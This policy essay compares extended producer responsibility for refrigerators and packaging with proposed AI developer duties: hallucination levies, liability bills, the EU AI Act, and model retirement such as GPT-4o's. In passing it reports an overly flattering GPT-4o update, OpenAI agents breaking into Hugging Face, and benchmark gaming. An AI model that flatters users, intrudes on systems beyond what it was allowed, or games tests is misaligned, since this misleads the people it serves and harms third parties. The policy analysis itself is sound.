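# Extended producer responsibility as a model for AI developers' lifecycle obligations

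## How extended producer responsibility works for electronics and packaging

Extended producer responsibility (EPR) is the environmental policy principle that producers remain responsible for their products after sale, above all when the products become waste. Without EPR, the town council collects a discarded refrigerator or shampoo bottle, and taxpayers pay for it. Under EPR, the company that sold the product pays, and in some schemes it must also organise the collection. The European Union now applies the principle to packaging, batteries, textiles, electronics, vehicles and single-use plastics. More recently, lawmakers and researchers have begun to ask what the organisations that train AI models ("developers") should owe after they release a model. Few of their proposals mention EPR by name, but most share some of its structure, and three decades of waste policy give some idea of what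 to expect from such duties.

### Lindhqvist's principle

The Swedish researcher Thomas Lindhqvist introduced the term "extended producer responsibility" (EPR) in a 1990 report to Sweden's environment ministry, written with Karl Lidgren. A Swedish government bill of 1975 had already stated that manufacturers should know, before production starts, what will happen to a product when it is thrown away, but hardly any law made them act on this. *Extended Producer Responsibility in Cleaner Production* (Lindhqvist, 2000) recounts that waste plant operators kept pointing out that their problems came from the design of the products they had to burn or bury, which they could not control. Because producers could control it, Lindhqvist aimed EPR at design from the start. His formal definition, from a second ministry report in 1992, describes a strategy for lowering a product's total environmental impact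 by making its manufacturer "responsible for the entire life-cycle of the product", especially for take-back (the duty to accept or collect used products), recycling and disposal.

Lindhqvist distinguished four kinds of producer responsibility. Liability means that the producer pays for proven environmental damage from the product. Economic responsibility means that it covers all or part of the running costs, such as collection and recycling, either directly or through a fee. Physical responsibility means that it takes part in handling the products themselves, and informative responsibility means that it must supply information about their environmental properties. His diagram also includes ownership, in which the manufacturer keeps title to its products throughout their life and so never passes the problem of dealing with them to someone else. A scheme can impose any of the four responsibilities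 without the others, so a useful description of a scheme specifies which ones the producer has.

### One refrigerator under the EU rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/19/EU on waste electrical and electronic equipment (WEEE)* (2012) applies the term "producer" to companies that manufacture under their own brand in a member state, importers, and foreign web shops that sell directly to users. If a Dublin firm imports a refrigerator from Turkey and sells it to Irish households, the producer is the Dublin firm, not the Turkish factory. The definition is presumably this wide so that national authorities have somebody they can reach.

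The duties begin when the firm first supplies the refrigerator on the Irish market, which the directive calls placing it on the market. The firm joins the national register of producers and reports what it sells. According to the EPA's *WEEE highlights from 2024*, Producer Register Limited passes these sales data to the agency, which compiles the national statistics for Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Within a year of launching a new model, the firm must also tell repair and treatment centres, free of charge, what the model contains and where the dangerous substances are. Because refrigerators last a long time and the firm may close before this one is discarded, the firm must also guarantee that there will be money to deal with the waste. It can do this through membership of a financing scheme, recycling insurance or a blocked bank account.

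Few producers run their own collection. According to *Extended producer responsibility* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), producers usually join a producer responsibility organisation (PRO), which collects fees from many producers and meets their EPR duties for them. The Dublin firm pays its PRO according to the quantity it puts on the market.

About fifteen years later, the household buys a new refrigerator. The shop that supplies it must normally accept the old one free of charge, or the household can take it to a public collection point. Large electronics shops must also accept very small devices, up to 25 centimetres, from people who buy nothing. Producers pay the costs from the collection point onwards. A licensed plant drains all fluids, removes the hazardous parts and recovers the materials. It keeps records by weight because the recovery targets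 are set by weight.

In Lindhqvist's terms, the Dublin firm has economic responsibility, which it meets through its fee; physical responsibility, which the PRO carries out on its behalf; and informative responsibility towards the treatment centres. Other laws cover liability for damage.

### How packaging differs

A yoghurt pot becomes waste within weeks, so this year's producer fees can pay for roughly this year's waste, and the company that filled the pot is usually still in business when someone throws it away. People don't take yoghurt pots back to the shop, so packaging schemes rely heavily on household waste collection. In some countries the producer responsibility organisation (PRO) only pays for that service, while in others it helps run it.

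The rules for electronics and packaging also differ in legal form. The WEEE Directive takes effect through 27 sets of national law, whereas the EU's Packaging and Packaging Waste Regulation has applied directly in every member state since 12 August 2026. EPRS expects administration and enforcement to keep varying between countries. The regulation brings binding recycling targets and harmonised reporting, as CIRCPACK by Veolia's *EPR system performance in the European Union* (2026) notes, and the consultancy Publyon adds that it ties compliance more closely to packaging design. Belgium had already gone further than most. Its PRO for household packaging, Fost Plus, must meet waste reduction and reuse targets and spend 2% of its budget on preventing waste. Hauschke (2026), in *Rewiring Producer Responsibility for E-Waste*, recommends this arrangement as an example for electronics.

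### Who keeps the savings from a better design

Lindhqvist wanted producers to bear the cost of waste so that they would design products to avoid it. Whether a producer has that incentive depends on how the producer responsibility organization (PRO) divides the cost among its members.

Suppose that refrigerator makers share one producer responsibility organization (PRO), which divides its yearly costs by market share. If a maker with 10% of the market redesigned its refrigerators to be easier to dismantle, the PRO might save €1 million a year and pass the saving on through lower fees. The maker would get €100,000 of it and its competitors €900,000. If the redesign cost €300,000 a year, the industry would gain €700,000 overall, but the maker would lose €200,000, so it would not go ahead. In general, a producer with market share *s* keeps only *s* × *S* of a saving *S*, and has no financial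 reason to spend more than that to achieve it. If each maker instead paid for treating its own refrigerators, this one would keep the full €1 million and go ahead with the redesign.

Lindhqvist argued that producer responsibility feeds back into design only when the costs reach the individual manufacturer. In principle, the WEEE Directive does this by making each producer responsible for financing the waste from its own newer products, either alone or through a collective scheme. But once a producer joins a scheme that charges by quantity, its fee no longer depends on what its own machines cost to take apart. To bill each brand for its own waste, someone would have to pay to sort or sample the returned machines by brand. *Extended Producer Responsibility as a Driver for Design Change* (Tojo, 2004) describes a range of mechanisms for doing this.

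Fee modulation is the cheaper solution. The PRO still pools its costs but adjusts each producer's fee based on its product's design. To restore the incentive in the example, it could cut the redesigning maker's fee by the full €1 million and leave the other fees unchanged.

That works if the PRO knows how much a given design saves. For a yoghurt pot, it has a fair chance of finding out. For complex products with long lives, Lindhqvist thought nobody could estimate future costs well enough to set fully accurate fees, and he favoured having producers pay in advance and receive a refund if the waste costs less to handle than expected.

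The fees are also small. Zero Waste Europe's *Designing EPR to foster the EU's competitiveness and strategic autonomy* (2025), a study from a campaign group, puts them at typically less than 2% of a product's cost and sometimes as little as 0.1%. On a €500 refrigerator, a 2% fee is €10, so a 30% discount for good design saves the producer €3, which seems unlikely to change how the refrigerator is designed. PROs have little room to strengthen the incentive, because EU law ties their fees to the necessary costs of managing waste. Hauschke warns that where several PROs compete for members, they also have reason to undercut one another. Hauschke and Lindhqvist propose different ways to make what a producer pays reflect its designs. Hauschke would require every producer to join a PRO and apply the same bonuses and penalties across the EU, while Lindhqvist proposed billing each manufacturer individually.

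### What the schemes have achieved

Eurostat's *Waste statistics* (2025) reports an EU collection rate for electronics of 37.5% in 2023, well below the 65% target. Only Bulgaria, Latvia and Slovakia reached that target, while Poland met an alternative one.

The collection rate is low partly because of how it is calculated. It compares the weight collected in a year with the average annual weight sold in the previous three years, but most discarded equipment is older than that, and sales have grown by 89% since 2012. Eurostat's figures show that the EU collected 5.2 million tonnes in 2023, a rate of 37.5%, which implies average recent sales of about 13.9 million tonnes a year. Sales in 2012 were 7.6 million tonnes. If every appliance lasted exactly eleven years and was then collected, the 2023 rate would still have been only about 55%. Ireland's rate fell from 64% in 2021 to 44% in 2023, and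 O'Reilly, in slides that the Irish environment agency published, lists rising consumption and long-lived equipment next to those figures.

The alternative measure compares the waste collected with the waste generated in the same year. This makes more sense, though it relies on estimates of how long products last. The trade magazine Resource Recycling (2023) reports that collection by this measure rose from 40% in 2014 to 54% in 2021. That is real progress, but it is well below the 85% target and leaves nearly half of the waste outside official channels.

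Packaging does better than electronics. ERP's *High-level summary of Eurostat waste statistics* (2026) reports that by 2023, 16 EU member states had reached the 65% recycling target for 2025.

Whether EPR has changed the products is harder to establish. Lindhqvist concluded in 2000 that Germany's packaging rules and similar schemes could influence design as well as collection and recycling. He was assessing his own idea, and he relied mostly on qualitative comparison of schemes because he found the available statistics rudimentary and often of doubtful quality. Zero Waste Europe, drawing on case studies, existing literature and expert opinion, found minimal influence on design. It notes that packaging waste per head has grown by 20% over the last 20 years and that refillable drinks packaging has declined. Neither study includes a similar market without EPR for comparison, so the growth in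 waste could have come from rising consumption and might have been greater without EPR. Zero Waste Europe concedes as much about refillables. The size of the fees seems to be better evidence, because an incentive of 2% or less could hardly have had much effect. The official evaluation of the WEEE Directive, as summarized by Hauschke, also found too little incentive for prevention, reuse and repair.

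Critics attribute this to a narrowing of the idea. Lindhqvist's definition covers the whole life of a product, and he insisted that EPR was more than another name for take-back. The EU's general waste law, however, defines EPR as covering only the "waste stage". Zero Waste Europe traces the difference to the 1990s, when municipalities faced rising disposal costs and wanted someone else to pay them. The group adds that a PRO whose business is managing waste develops an interest in having waste to manage. Producers' fees can also fund repair. Since December 2022, fees in France have financed an immediate discount for customers who have an appliance repaired, and the scheme supported more than 165,000 repairs in its first year.

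Some producers pay nothing. A web shop outside the EU that ships a hairdryer to a household in Lyon is a producer under the directive and should register in France. If it doesn't, the hairdryer still ends up at a French collection point, and the registered producers pay for it. If such free-riders accounted for 10% of the waste, the other producers would pay about 11% more than they should, and honest sellers would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Hauschke wants online platforms to check that their sellers comply, and to take over the legal and financial responsibility when EU law can't reach anyone else able to bear it.

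To cut paperwork, the European Commission has proposed suspending until 2035 some of the rules that require producers based in one member state to appoint a representative in another where they sell. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), the Czech government objected to handling this measure separately when a general reform of EPR, the Circular Economy Act, was already on its way. Singsit (2026), in *European industry groups urge ‘harmonised’ EPR rules in upcoming CEA*, described the act as still to come in late October.

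### Products sold before the duty existed

When the EU first made producers pay for electronic waste, homes and offices were already full of equipment whose makers had not included disposal in the price, and some of those makers no longer existed. For household equipment from before 13 August 2005, which the directive calls historical waste, all producers active when the costs arise contribute in proportion, for example by market share. A company with 10% of today's refrigerator sales may pay 10% of the cost of scrapping old refrigerators, including those its competitors built before it was founded. This raises money for disposal but cannot improve the design of machines that already exist.

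A dispute over solar panels raised the question of how far back an individual producer's duty can reach. The EU brought panels under the rules only in 2012, but the directive made producers pay for managing the waste from panels sold to businesses since August 2005. Czech law instead charged solar plant operators for older panels. Vysočina Wind, an operator that had paid about €59,500 in contributions, sued the Czech state, arguing that the directive required producers to pay.

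In *VYSOČINA WIND a.s. v Česká republika* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the directive's duty for panels that reached the market between 13 August 2005 and 13 August 2012, the day the directive entered into force. The duty still applies to panels that reached the market from that day on, and member states may not shift it to users.

The case depended on whether the duty was retroactive. The Czech court that referred the question had leaned towards the view that it was not, because the duty arises only when a panel becomes waste, which for most panels lay in the future. The judges disagreed. Earlier EU law had let each state choose who would pay, and producers had sold their panels at prices that reflected that choice. They could no longer change either the price or the panel. A rule that reassigns such costs "subsequently and unforeseeably" breaches legal certainty.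 The judges also reasoned that EPR was supposed to encourage better design, and a producer cannot design for a cost it could not foresee. They found it insufficient that a 2002 directive had mentioned solar panels as a possible later addition.

The EU rewrote the directive in 2024 along the lines of the judgment. Producers are now responsible for solar panels placed on the market from 13 August 2012, and for other kinds of equipment that the EU added later, from 15 August 2018. However, Czech Daily's *The state does not have to pay damages to the photovoltaic plant* reports that the Czech Supreme Court dismissed Vysočina Wind's own claim.

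## Proposals to make developers pay or answer for downstream use

A lawyer who drafts a brief with an AI model has to check that the cases it cites exist, because models sometimes present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. The model's developer pays nothing for this checking. Similarly, before EPR, town councils had to deal with discarded shampoo bottles at no cost to the producers. Proposals to move such costs to AI developers take the form of a fee, a public fund or legal liability, and only the fee proposal explicitly draws on EPR.

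### A fee for hallucinations

A 2026 post on the website of vibeagentmaking proposed EPR for hallucinations. The company sells software that logs what AI models produce, so it has a commercial interest in verification. Under the proposal, developers of general-purpose models would join a register and report how many queries their models answer, by subject area and model version, along with accuracy scores. They would pay a levy on each use of the model, scaled to total usage and to accuracy on benchmarks (standardised tests). A body similar to a PRO would spend the money on citation checkers and databases of verified facts. The scheme would probably start with high-stakes subjects. Developers would also be liable for individual incidents where somebody downstream can document harm.

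In Lindhqvist's terms, the levy is economic responsibility, the usage reports are informative responsibility, and the payments for incidents are liability. Scaling the levy to accuracy is a form of fee modulation. Suppose two developers' models each answer a billion legal questions a year, and 2% of one model's answers and 10% of the other's contain false statements. A flat levy of $0.001 per answer would cost each developer $1 million a year. A levy of $0.01 per false answer would cost the more accurate developer $200,000 and the less accurate one $1 million. The less accurate developer could then save $500,000 a year by halving its error rate.

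Nobody can check a billion answers, however, so the levy would depend on benchmarks. A developer could improve its score by training its model for the test or making it decline difficult questions. False answers also differ in how much harm they do. An invented case that the lawyer notices wastes a few minutes, while one that reaches the judge may cause the client to lose the lawsuit.

The post itself lists four ways the analogy fails. A plastic bottle lasts for centuries, but people can correct a false citation as soon as they notice it. A false answer is also harder to attribute to one producer than a branded bottle, because one company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third connected it to its own documents. AI usage is growing so fast that a fee based on today's volume may be out of date before anyone collects it. And industry often ends up running packaging schemes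 in its own interest, so an industry-funded checking body might set the acceptable error rate at whatever the largest developers already achieve.

Identifying the producer of an AI model can be difficult, but a levy could fall on whichever company runs it, just as the EU's electronics rules treat an importer as the producer of a refrigerator it didn't build. However, the company running the model may be unable to make it more accurate, in which case the levy would raise money without improving the model.

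In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) make a related scholarly argument, although they don't propose a hallucination fee. They count hallucinations among AI's possible externalities, meaning costs that fall on others and aren't included in market prices. Users spend time and money verifying outputs, and more correcting decisions that relied on false ones. This argument seems stronger for the court and the opposing party than for the lawyer, who chose the tool and can pay less for an unreliable one.

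The instruments they discuss include a tax on tokens (the units of text that models process) and lower taxes for systems that do well on benchmarks. They warn that firms could satisfy the benchmarks without reducing the risk much. A tax on purchased AI services might push companies to develop their own models, and a tax on all training would discourage downstream developers from adapting models to their purpose, which is often beneficial. They count misinformation among the harms that are harder to price, because its effects are diffuse and difficult to trace to particular outputs. The revenue wouldn't reach the people who do the checking unless the law reserved it for them.

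### A fund for public costs

Other costs of AI may fall on state budgets. Frazier (2024), in *Building an AI Superfund*, suggests recovering them the way Vermont's Climate Superfund Act recovers the costs of climate damage. That act requires companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years to pay a proportional share of the state's climate costs, whether or not they did anything wrong. The state plans to spend the money on repairs and adaptation.

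Frazier's version would charge both AI developers and large companies that adopt AI. If advances in AI contributed to a rise in cyberattacks, model developers would pay part of the state's recovery costs. Companies whose adoption of AI caused the most unemployment would help pay to support workers and their communities.

Frazier gives no formula for the contributions, but he thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it sounds because a handful of companies dominate the market. Suppose a state spends $100 million on recovering from cyberattacks, attributes 30% of that to AI, and splits that share among developers by usage. A developer with 40% of usage would pay $12 million. To defend the 30%, the state would need to know how many attacks would have happened without AI, and Frazier concedes that tracing attacks is "a big assumption".

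The 40% share, which is based on usage, is also open to challenge. Emissions are a sensible basis for dividing climate costs because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally whoever emits it. Usage is less suitable because a request for malicious code carries more risk than a request for a recipe. A developer whose model refused every malicious request would still pay its 40%. The contributions are a form of economic responsibility and resemble the EU's market-share rule for historical waste.

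Frazier expects companies to challenge Vermont's law in court. They could argue that it violates their right to due process or the US constitution's limits on ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was legal at the time. The ex post facto argument resembles the one that succeeded in the Vysočina Wind case. A state could avoid much of this problem by creating the fund first and charging developers only for harm from models released afterwards. This would also fit Frazier's argument that developers can choose not to release a model likely to help attackers.

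Attribution would remain a problem. When Frazier wrote in October 2024, Vermont was still working out how to calculate its own shares. Faivre and Cen suggest a tax on unusually high profits for widespread harms that are hard to trace. Such a tax needs no attribution, but it gives a developer no particular reason to make its model safer.

### Treating the developer as a manufacturer

Liability proposals would make developers answer for particular injuries. In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for US state legislatures to adopt. It classes the most capable general-purpose AI models as products under existing state law and their developers as manufacturers. Injured people would still have to show that the model was defective and caused their injury. To judge whether it was defective, courts would consider whether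 people could realistically have stopped the model, how the developer guarded against misuse and how thoroughly it tested the model before release. A federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would also class AI systems as products, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

A developer could avoid being treated as the manufacturer by proving that somebody else substantially altered the model. It would have to show, to a standard of more likely than not, that the alteration materially changed the model's behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change was the proximate cause of the harm (a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible). Routine fine-tuning, meaning further training on new examples, would not count as a substantial alteration, and neither would any change that the developer should have known the release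 would enable.

That last condition matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download. The bill lists removing safety training through fine-tuning among the dangers developers should guard against, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each counts as a manufacturer, including the one that trained the base model and the one that released the weights.

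Distributors and deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) can also be liable under the bill. The Institute's summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), states that only frontier developers are liable, but also that distributors and deployers can share liability. The bill's text supports the second statement.

The bill also voids contracts that make other companies in the chain cover a developer's liability, and terms of service that waive or limit users' claims. The Institute argues that developers now use such contracts to pass liability to smaller firms with little ability to test or fix the model. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) similarly argues for joint liability, because the last company in contact with the user may lack the knowledge and power to correct a false output, a complaint that waste plant operators also made.

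The bill would apply to harm that occurs from 90 days after enactment, no matter how long ago the developer released the model. This seems fair for a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls, because the developer can still correct or withdraw it. But a developer cannot recall weights that people downloaded years ago, so its position is closer to that of the solar panel producers in the Vysočina Wind case.

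### A $10 million claim

Suppose a small firm fine-tunes a developer's model to advise on drug doses and sells it to a chain of clinics. The model recommends dangerous doses, patients suffer $10 million of harm, and the clinics go bankrupt. A court finds the model defective and decides that the developer, the fine-tuner and the clinics were each a proximate cause of the whole harm. It assigns 50% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the fine-tuner and 20% to the clinics.

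The bill makes liability joint and several, so the patients can collect the full $10 million from any one of the companies. They will probably choose the developer, because it has the most money. The developer can then recover $3 million from the fine-tuner but nothing from the clinics, so it pays $7 million. The bill does not specify who bears a bankrupt company's share. If the state's general rules split the clinics' $2 million in proportion to the remaining shares, the developer pays $6.25 million and the fine-tuner $3.75 million. Either way, the patients receive the full amount, whereas they would get only $8 million if each company owed just its own share.

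The bill prevents a contract from changing this outcome. Even if the fine-tuner had promised to reimburse the developer for any claims, the developer could not enforce that promise. Otherwise, the fine-tuner would have to cover the developer's losses as well as its own, and it might go bankrupt too.

If the developer proves that unforeseeable fine-tuning caused the harm, the fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer and the developer presumably owes nothing. If the fine-tuner has only $1 million, $9 million of the patients' damages goes unpaid. The Institute's bill requires neither insurance nor a financial guarantee like the one EU electronics law requires of producers.

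This is liability in Lindhqvist's terms, extended beyond environmental damage. The payments go to those harmed rather than to a service such as recycling or fact-checking.

### The EU's revised product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which is already adopted, partly overlaps with these proposals. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. The preamble confirms that this includes AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before that date. The directive covers only products that reach the market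 or enter service after 8 December 2026, so it avoids the dispute over older models that the Institute's bill could cause.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after sale. Under the directive, it loses this defence if it still controls the product and the defect comes from the software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Being able to supply updates counts as control, so the developer of a hosted model would remain responsible for new defects as long as it could change the model. EPR duties, by contrast, do not depend on whether the producer still controls the product.

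Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer’s liability for continuous product learning*, agrees that control is the crucial factor for products that keep learning. He criticises the directive's general ten-year limit on claims, which starts when the product reaches the market, because such a product may develop a defect much later.

Under the directive, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. As in the Institute's bill, liability is joint and several, and a contract cannot limit liability to the injured person. Unlike the bill, the directive gives manufacturers a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given scientific knowledge at the time.

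The directive would do little to compensate people harmed by hallucinations. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses, so a client who lost money because a lawyer filed invented cases could not claim. It also does not treat information as a product, and Izquierdo Grau considers it contentious whether it covers a stand-alone chatbot that gives harmful medical advice.

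The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead. The exclusion does not apply to software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

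When victims cannot collect because the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, member states may set up compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money. A scheme that AI developers paid into would be much like a PRO. It could help the patients in the example if the fine-tuner were the only liable company and could not pay.

### The dispute over further EU rules

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. On 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that national governments had been reluctant to take the proposal forward and that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already covered some of the same issues (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Brando Benifei,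 who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued in an interview that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament from Sweden, said that the AI Act gave Europe a full rulebook, although parts of it do not yet apply. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a liability act that extends to the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He raised it after OpenAI's agents (models that act autonomously) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026.

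The revised product liability rules protect only natural persons, so Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation under them even if they had already applied. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a wider concern about agents that cause harm during testing, before commercial deployment. A model at that stage may not yet count as a product on the market. The critics seem to be right that the existing liability rules leave a gap on these two points.

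### Careful developers and unprovable harm

The main objection to fees is that they charge careful and careless developers alike. This is true of a flat levy. A levy scaled to accuracy does distinguish between them, but only as well as the benchmark used to measure accuracy. Lawsuits, by contrast, reach only the harm that somebody can prove.

Lawsuits, like the pooled costs of refrigerators, can leave a producer paying for only part of the harm it causes. If victims can prove their case one time in ten, the developer expects to pay a tenth of the harm and has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing it. Lawyers who spend hours checking citations have almost no chance of a successful claim for that time. A fund that split the cost by market share would at least give a developer with 40% of the market a reason to spend up to 40% of the harm it could prevent, if the state could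 measure the cost. A lawsuit probably gives the stronger incentive for the patients' injuries, where there are medical records and a known model.

Strict liability lets more victims recover damages, because they don't have to prove carelessness. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts consider too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that runs the standard safety tests is unlikely to be liable when somebody gets around its safeguards and runs a huge scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail. Weil would treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, where people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were.

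He argues that this would slow innovation only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This argument holds if the developer and its customers receive most of the benefits. If a model also benefits people who never pay for it, full liability could discourage a worthwhile release.

Weil's harder problem is a catastrophe so large that no company or insurer could pay for it. Liability gives a developer no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay. He therefore proposes punitive damages for near misses, meaning smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Suppose a company can pay at most $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If 1,000 near misses occurred for every catastrophe, damages of $1 billion each would cover the full risk. With only ten near misses, they would cover 1% of it. Weil accepts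 that his approach fails if near misses are rare, and that liability works poorly for misinformation and other harms with long chains of causes.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a companion to the product liability bill, adopts part of this argument. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as at least 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, and would exempt independent deployers and fine-tuners that are not frontier developers. Developers that release weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release. But the bill has no punitive damages for near misses, and an accident that killed 20 people would normally fall below its threshold. It therefore applies mainly to disasters so large that Weil expects developers to run out of money, and it doesn't require them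 to carry insurance.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, considers liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover and reduce the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work beforehand. A developer that looks hard for dangers may produce evidence for a future plaintiff, which discourages looking. The Institute's product liability bill would partly counter this disincentive. Developers would have to keep their test results and incident reports for at least six years, and courts could draw conclusions against those that failed to produce them. Courts could also count poor testing towards a finding that the model was defective.

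## What developers owe while a model is in service and when it is retired

A refrigerator maker loses control of its product when it sells it. The developer of a hosted model sells only access and keeps the model, which is close to the arrangement Lindhqvist called ownership. The developer can therefore correct a fault for every user overnight, but it can also end every user's access on a date it chooses. Lawmakers have paid far more attention to faults than to the withdrawal of access.

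### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is usually its developer. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, summarise these duties as documentation, information for downstream developers and copyright compliance, with further duties for models that present systemic risk. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date and give companies that build the model into products enough information to understand what it can and can't do. These two duties are a form of informative responsibility, like the refrigerator firm's duty towards treatment centres.

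The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce the risks from its use, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

Developers of other general-purpose models have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release. The Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but that duty falls on the provider of the finished system. If fifty companies build such systems on one ordinary model with a hidden fault, each may have to discover the fault separately, because the model's developer, the only company that could fix it for all of them, has no duty to look for it.

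The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Regulation 2026/1744 has since revised the schedule for several high-risk duties.

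### Ordering a model off the market

Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means keeping it from reaching further customers. Recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it there. Article 93 extends both measures to general-purpose models by allowing the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also request that a provider meet its documentation duties, or reduce a systemic risk about which an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. A provider can withdraw and recall a hosted model at once by blocking access to it.

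SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from training the most expensive models until they could carry out a "full shutdown". In the final text, this meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, but only where the developer controlled them, so copies on other people's computers were not covered. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

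Neither law sets a minimum notice period for an ordinary commercial retirement. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to setting a minimum service life. It will require manufacturers of digital products to handle security vulnerabilities during a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027.

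The law covers hosted models only in part. It applies to software that a company places on the market, and to remote processing that the company is responsible for and that the software needs in order to work. A developer's own phone app, including the model running behind it, could therefore fall within the rules, but a model that customers reach only as an online service generally would not. Even where the support period applies, it concerns security, so a developer could presumably meet it while replacing the model behind the app with a different one.

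### The end of GPT-4o

Developers therefore mostly decide when hosted models disappear. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In August 2025 OpenAI removed it in favor of GPT-5, then restored it after users protested. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised ample notice of any future retirement.

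OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January, 15 days before it took effect. The company explained that newer models now had the warmth and creative support that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates demand among the paying subscribers for whom OpenAI had restored the model. If ChatGPT had 500 million daily users, 0.1% would still be half a million people.

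Users kept their conversations, which would continue with newer models, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Business customers could use GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until 3 April. But users lost the way the model behaved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the August removal and found attachment to the model, such as a sense of companionship, in about 27% of them. Other posts came from people who had adapted their work to GPT-4o and lost it without warning. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the Keep4o campaign and found that users also disputed whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had decided fairly. Both samples include only people who chose to post, so they show what users objected to but not how common those objections were.

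Safety was also an argument for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI had rolled back an overly flattering update to the model in April 2025, and it later described GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. A law that required developers to keep popular models running could prevent them from retiring harmful ones.

OpenAI is more formal with companies that connect their own software to its models through an API. It promises them at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. Yet on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o versions in its API would shut down on 14 January 2027, and its *Deprecations* list gives no reason for the shorter period. According to the same list, OpenAI had already removed the version that ChatGPT users knew best from the API on 17 February 2026. Wu notes that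 OpenAI never issued a fixed copy of that version.

### Broken products and unrepeatable research

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what happens to software when a model it depends on is shut down. He searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for changes that moved an application away from a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and compared the dates of those changes with the official shutdown dates. After correcting for false matches, he estimated that 82% of the changes came after the shutdown.

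That doesn't mean 82% of the applications broke. Two coders who read a sample classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working product. Some of the other applications were probably not in active use. But some failures were hard to notice. For example, a program for identifying dog breeds hid the error from its users and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

Applications moved late less often when they had longer notice. Among those using Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, 89% moved late, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. Kim estimates that the odds of moving late fall by roughly three quarters each time notice grows by a factor of about 2.7. On that estimate, extending notice from 60 to 180 days would reduce a late share of 89% to about 65%. The evidence is limited because it covers only 13 retirements, and the Assistants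 API was unusual in that leaving it meant rewriting code, which may have made people plan ahead. For one OpenAI model, 97% of changes were late despite six months' notice.

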